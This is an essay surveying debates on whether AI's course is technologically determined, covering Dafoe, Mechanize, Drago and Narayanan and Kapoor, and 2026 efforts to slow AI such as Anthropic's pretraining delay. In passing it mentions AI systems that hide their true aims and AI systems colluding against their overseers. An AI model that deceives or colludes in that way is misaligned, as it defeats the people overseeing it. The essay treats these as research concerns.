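Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, applies the theory to AI through an idea he calls value erosion. Whenever a high-stakes contest forces a trade-off between performance and something people value, competitors are under pressure to give up what they value. Safety is the usual example, but it could also be privacy or equality. He cites talking points that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had prepared for Congress, which said that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese firms. The example illustrates the argument well, and also shows how convenient it is for a company that wants to avoid government intervention.

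To estimate how much risk rivals might accept, Dafoe uses a game theory model called the war of attrition, in which two sides keep raising the risk until one gives up. Under standard simplifying assumptions, each side accepts, on average, a loss equal to a third of what the prize is worth to it. Suppose a leader thinks winning the AI race would be as much better than the present as a nuclear war would be worse. Dafoe infers that this leader should be willing to run up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war. Because the third is an average, some contests in the model would go further. The number depends entirely on how large the leader thinks the prize is, so persuading leaders that it is smaller should reduce the danger. Dafoe expects real races to be worse than the model for several reasons, including that each side may think its own conduct is safer than its rival's.

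He describes a way out through agreements that change the rules of the race by defining which actions are too risky and giving each side some means of checking on the other. He thinks this will probably be harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because AI has far more civilian value, the knowledge behind it is more widely spread, and it is harder to inspect. The openness that reassures a rival may also reveal secrets to it.

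The same chapter contains the claim in Dafoe's work that is closest to Marx's line that the steam-mill gives you a certain society. Many people take comfort from the last two centuries, when technology advanced and ordinary people became richer and freer. Dafoe suggests that this may have happened because industrial machinery made human labour more productive, so a strong country needed educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaces more labour than it assists, and governments need their citizens less, competition might stop favouring those freedoms. The argument is conditional, and Dafoe says it needs much more work, but it is more specific than Marx's aphorism because he identifies what would have to change for the social order to change.

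### What he thinks people can still shape

By the time of the 2025 interview, Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, though he discussed this part of his work in a personal capacity. The theory that competition makes technology hard to stop is convenient for someone in that job. But he published it years before he took the job, and the argument has to be judged on its merits.

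On the sequence question, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AI breakthroughs seem to have a time window. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind modern AI, long before computing power was cheap enough for those ideas to have much impact, so the breakthrough could not have come much earlier. Once computing power was cheap enough, any PhD student could run the experiments, so somebody would probably have found the breakthrough before long.

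This is a better argument than Heilbroner's list of simultaneous inventions, because it explains why several people would invent the same thing at about the same time. But it leaves the falling price of computing unexplained. That price fell because firms and governments spent heavily on chips, and they could have spent less. Whoever controls the supply of computing power may therefore be able to move the window, even if a researcher would find that hard.

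Even if it is hard to change when technologies arrive, people might still change the order in which they arrive. Differential technological development is the attempt to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Dafoe's favourite example is the seatbelt, which people could in principle have invented before the car. Someone could also prepare a vaccine before a disease spreads, or make solar power cheap enough to replace fossil fuels.

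Dafoe calls redirecting technology a very important idea but gives reasons to doubt that it is feasible. Someone who wants to do it must first identify two paths that would both work with some extra effort, including one that others are not already pursuing. This is hard because spotting even one such path is worth a lot of money, so others in the market are already looking. They must then predict where each path leads, including what later inventions it would make possible and how those would affect society. This is also hard, since people have a poor record of predicting even the direct effects of technology.

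Wiblin replied that AI safety is an easier case than this suggests, because the aim is to do more of something almost everyone wants, and nobody is choosing between safe AI and a rival product that is unsafe on purpose. Dafoe agreed that safety research is a very good bet overall, but said the market might have paid for much of it anyway. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and also made chatbots much more useful. He suggested that if those researchers had not worked on it, the method might have arrived perhaps two years later, when companies found they could not sell their products without it.

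The two-year figure is an illustrative guess. Even if it is right, the effort could still matter, because differential development is about the order in which technologies arrive. If a protective technology and a dangerous one would otherwise arrive a year apart, a two-year shift could reverse their order. Dafoe concludes that safety researchers should look for work that the market would not do in time. His example is an AI system that hides its true aims. This problem might not appear in earlier, weaker systems, so companies would have little commercial reason to solve it before it became dangerous.

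Like Hughes, Dafoe thinks the start of a large investment is an especially important time to choose, and he advises anyone making one to ask beforehand whether it will close off other paths. He doesn't press the point strongly, because he suspects that most stories about technology locking in the wrong path are exaggerated and that the winning path usually had better costs and benefits.

Dafoe sees the most room for choice in what kind of advanced AI people build. He uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for systems that are better than humans at most tasks, and he stresses that this covers a vast range of possible systems, which could acquire their abilities in different orders. One might become superhuman at materials science while still an amateur at cooperation, and another might do the reverse. Some safety researchers prefer the first, since an AI with poor social skills should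 find it harder to outwit people. Dafoe prefers to develop cooperative skill early, so that AI can help people and states settle their conflicts before faster technical change makes those conflicts worse. He admits that the same skill could help AI systems collude against their overseers.

Dafoe's career suggests that he also gives individuals considerable weight. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind partly because at pivotal moments so much depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room, and he mentioned Alexander Hamilton. Three years earlier, in *AI Governance*, he had warned that people who credit leaders such as the American Founding Fathers with shaping history may be overlooking the effects of competition and economic conditions. The two remarks are compatible if leaders matter most early on, before rivals have committed themselves and the rules of the contest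 are settled.

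## Is the course of AI already fixed?

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue that nobody can steer AI. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the bottom. They call the choice between building tools that help workers and agents that replace them a false one, because the agents would be so useful that somebody is bound to build them. In their view, people can decide only whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

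Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover technologies rather than choose them, since each invention depends on earlier ones. They also argue that civilisation does not control its path, because efforts to prevent a technology fail when it gives its users a large and quick advantage. The first thesis is very close to Heilbroner's grand avenue and the second to Dafoe's account of competition, but the paper does not cite Heilbroner, Dafoe or Marx. It quotes Robert Merton, whose work on simultaneous invention Heilbroner also used.

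### From invention to use

Their cases of simultaneous invention include the telephone again, as well as the jet engine and aluminium smelting. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the smelting process in 1886. This is better evidence than the telephone because the two men worked an ocean apart, though they had learned much the same chemistry.

The essay improves on Heilbroner by comparing isolated civilisations, which he did only in a footnote. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had developed apart from his own for over 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, monumental stone buildings, a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a professional army. Neither could have copied the other, so this is evidence that farming societies tend to develop some of the same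 things. It is weaker evidence of a fixed sequence, because it shows what both had by 1519 but not the order in which they got it. The essay also leaves out what only the Spanish had, such as iron tools and ocean-going ships.

Barnett and colleagues expect readers to object that countries have held back nuclear power and human cloning. They reply that nuclear power has good substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning would take decades to bring benefits. They think the true test is a technology with no substitute, and their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They also point out that Britain failed to stop people from smuggling its industrial machinery abroad in the 19th century, and that the United States failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

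These cases show how hard it is to stop a useful technology from spreading, but nuclear weapons fit the essay's argument poorly. Only nine countries have them, several others could build them but have not, and no country has used one in war since 1945. People did not prevent the invention, but so far they have done much better at limiting who has the weapon and how it is used. Barnett and colleagues partly concede this, writing that delaying or regulating the use of a technology may be possible.

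The history doesn't support the further step from "this will be invented" to "this is how it will be used". For that step they rely on an economic argument, illustrated by cleaning a room. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room. A robot that works alone removes this limit, and a manufacturer could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms. They argue that the same logic applies to virtually every job.

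This is a good reason to expect somebody to build such robots and many firms to buy them. It doesn't settle who will own them, who will receive the income, or which jobs the law will reserve for people. Heilbroner went no further than this. Barnett and colleagues do when they claim that certain social structures *must* emerge at given stages of development, which is nearly Marx's claim about the mills. The Aztec and Spanish monarchies fit that claim, but the Iroquois and the Inca don't, because they had similar tools and yet the Iroquois were egalitarian and the Inca hierarchical.

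Barnett's other writing also suggests that the social order is not yet fixed. In a passage that Drago (2025) quotes in *Technocalvinism*, Barnett guessed that wages had roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. Mechanize answers, in a post that Drago also quotes, that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale and that the wealth from automation will be widely shared. That may be true, but it is a forecast about politics, and the order of inventions does not guarantee it.

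### Can people change the order?

Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that builds AI models for individual users. He named his essay after John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. He accepts that inventions depend on earlier inventions, but argues that people at a given level of technology can still choose what to develop first. For example, they can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows.

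He answers the comparison with Spain by pointing out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Inca had llamas but used them as pack animals instead of harnessing them to carts. The historians may still be right, since a handcart is not much use on a steep path. But the wheel shows that a society can have an invention without putting it to practical use.

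His best example of changing the order is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it while it still cost more than fossil fuels, and the price fell as producers gained experience. People saw the harm fossil fuels were doing and developed this substitute on purpose, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat substitutes as a lucky circumstance that makes a technology easy to restrain.

Drago also cites the Moon landings and the AI industry itself. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, though this was not the most profitable choice. He concludes that people brought advanced AI forward by decades. That estimate is hard to check, but money and effort surely had some effect on the date.

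In all of these examples, people sped something up. One determined government or group of donors can do that alone, while slowing a technology requires everyone who could build it to hold back. Drago's evidence is therefore more useful to people who want to speed up protective technologies than to those who want to delay dangerous ones. It also does not resolve Dafoe's doubts about prediction.

Drago wants AI that makes people more productive without replacing them, including models that serve one person, systems small enough for people to run themselves, and powerful tools for narrow tasks. He admits that he can't guarantee such AI would compete with full automation. Part of his case was that AI agents were still clumsy in 2025, but this argument has since weakened. By July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that those companies believed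 they could be close to automating AI research.

Drago's argument is weaker when he says that Mechanize would not need to recruit engineers if automation were inevitable. He compares the company to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The joke, his only use of Marx, is fair, but someone can believe that automation is coming and still want to start early and make money from it.

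### Rare events and lasting paths

Another reply relies on chance. In *human agency at stake*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer senyakk responds to a colleague who argued that a few people and moments have far more influence than the rest, so histories diverge instead of converging. The standard example of such a moment is 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, nuclear war might have followed.

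Petrov's decision shows how much can depend on one person, but it is much weaker evidence about the order of inventions. A nuclear war might have set technology back by centuries without changing what people would need to know before they could build a computer. The argument works against Barnett and colleagues only if rare events send technology down a different path, not just stop or slow it.

Senyakk takes this side and thinks that chance affects how long societies differ but not where they end up. Printers in China had movable type long before Gutenberg, but it suited the few letters of the Latin alphabet much better than thousands of Chinese characters. Digital type has since removed that difference. In 1620 Cornelius Drebbel built a steerable submarine, but almost two centuries passed before anyone used one in combat. But this argument lets a believer in convergence wait indefinitely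 for the evidence.

Senyakk disagrees completely with Mechanize about who benefits from automation. Senyakk sees automation as inevitable but the distribution of its consequences as open, because that depends on who owns the machines. Senyakk cites Marx, along with Adam Smith and David Ricardo, as a source for the idea that production drives history, but does not mention the hand-mill. This is still the most Marxist position in the exchange, and it separates the arrival of a technology from its social effects more clearly than Marx's hand-mill line does.

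A determinist can also be more worried than the people at Mechanize. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay on Substack, argues that you can predict a good deal about a society from how it produces things. Rice needs shared irrigation, so it ties farmers to a larger group, while wheat suits family farms. Ploughing rewards physical strength more than hoeing does, and societies that used ploughs became more patriarchal. Researchers can measure these tendencies across many places, which makes them better support for a soft determinism than the mills were.

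The same reasoning makes the author afraid of full automation. If governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, citizens may have to rely on the kindness of their rulers. Dafoe made nearly the same argument in 2022, though the author doesn't cite him, Heilbroner or Marx. Barnett and colleagues promise cures and abundance in a short passage at the end of their essay, but *Water Above the Ocean* objects that they give no evidence.

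The essay's title replies to the stream metaphor. A lot of water is in lakes, clouds and glaciers rather than the ocean, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The author thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died in India. Even if the outcome is fixed, people care a great deal about how it comes about. The same essay supports adopting self-driving cars quickly to save lives, so the author does not oppose speed in general.

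### Rejecting the frame

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also explicitly reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI itself will determine its future. They distinguish the invention of new methods from the development of products that use them, and both from the much slower process of changing how organisations work. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

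Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this last process sets the pace of AI's effects on society. A hospital, for example, cannot safely hand decisions to a system that performs well on a test but fails on the hospital's own patients. Laws, liability and the consequences of errors slow the process further, especially where mistakes are dangerous. People therefore keep control mainly over deployment. They decide what a system may do without approval, who checks it and who pays when it goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

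This is a strong reply to anyone who infers the use of a technology from its invention. It is weaker against Barnett and colleagues' claim about the long run, since they already allow for delays such as this one of 40 years. It may also fail inside AI companies. A company that uses its own model for its own research does not have to wait for hospitals or customers, so the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is weakest there.

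*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines how such beliefs affect policy. It compares manifesto-style texts from three groups: people who fear that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, accelerationists who want to unleash AI, and critical scholars who stress the harm it already does. It looks at each group's hopes for the future, diagnosis of present society, view of science and technology, and beliefs about how much power people have over the risks. It finds that each story contains its own assumptions about risk, and that deterministic stories can narrow the range of policies that seem possible. Close reading is a reasonable way to find such assumptions, but it can't establish that a story changed any law. That would require tracing an idea from a manifesto into the drafting of a bill.

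### What attempts to slow AI can show

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried slowing down on its own. It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, but also that stopping its development is "infeasible and undesirable".

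The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay using a model of AI progress in which AI systems do more and more of the research that leads to their successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6 percent of the six weeks. The main reason is that Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop research. Its staff could keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run should start in January from a better position. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

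The figure comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed such an effect. It also doesn't measure Amodei's concern when he calls six weeks "very substantial". He is thinking of a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic could lose much of a lead in six weeks with hardly any change in when *somebody* reaches a dangerous capability. The estimate also doesn't measure the value of the extra security work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily rule out.

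The same model gives larger effects for a different rule, which makes a company wait before using a new AI model for its own research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Each delay is longer than the wait itself, probably because the rule applies again to every new model. The rule adds some friction to companies' research use of their own models, where Narayanan and Kapoor's account has the least. But research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even this rule falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for.

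Companies have an obvious reason not to do much more alone. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They are subject to the mechanism Dafoe describes, and their account matches his. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a partial way around this pressure, in which a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and restarts the research if its rivals do not follow. That would be a much better test of whether restraint can spread than a six-week delay that ends regardless of what rivals do.

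An agreement between rival companies to slow AI progress faces a legal obstacle in the United States. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them in a federal court in California, Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make paid subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

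The suit shows that a company can be sued even for publicly supporting a slowdown, but it is only an allegation and doesn't establish that agreements to slow down are illegal. A pause like Irving's, which invites rivals to join, might attract the same complaint. If the plaintiffs won, companies could still slow down alone and lose ground to competitors, or they could all be bound by a law. Dafoe's theory suggests that a law would work better than slowing down alone.

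Anthropic's delay is weak evidence of how well such a law would work, because a shared limit removes the pressure that made the delay short. A law would need something to measure, though, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but warn that companies could game the measure. An American law would also leave China free to continue. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause first and then try very hard to negotiate a deal with China.
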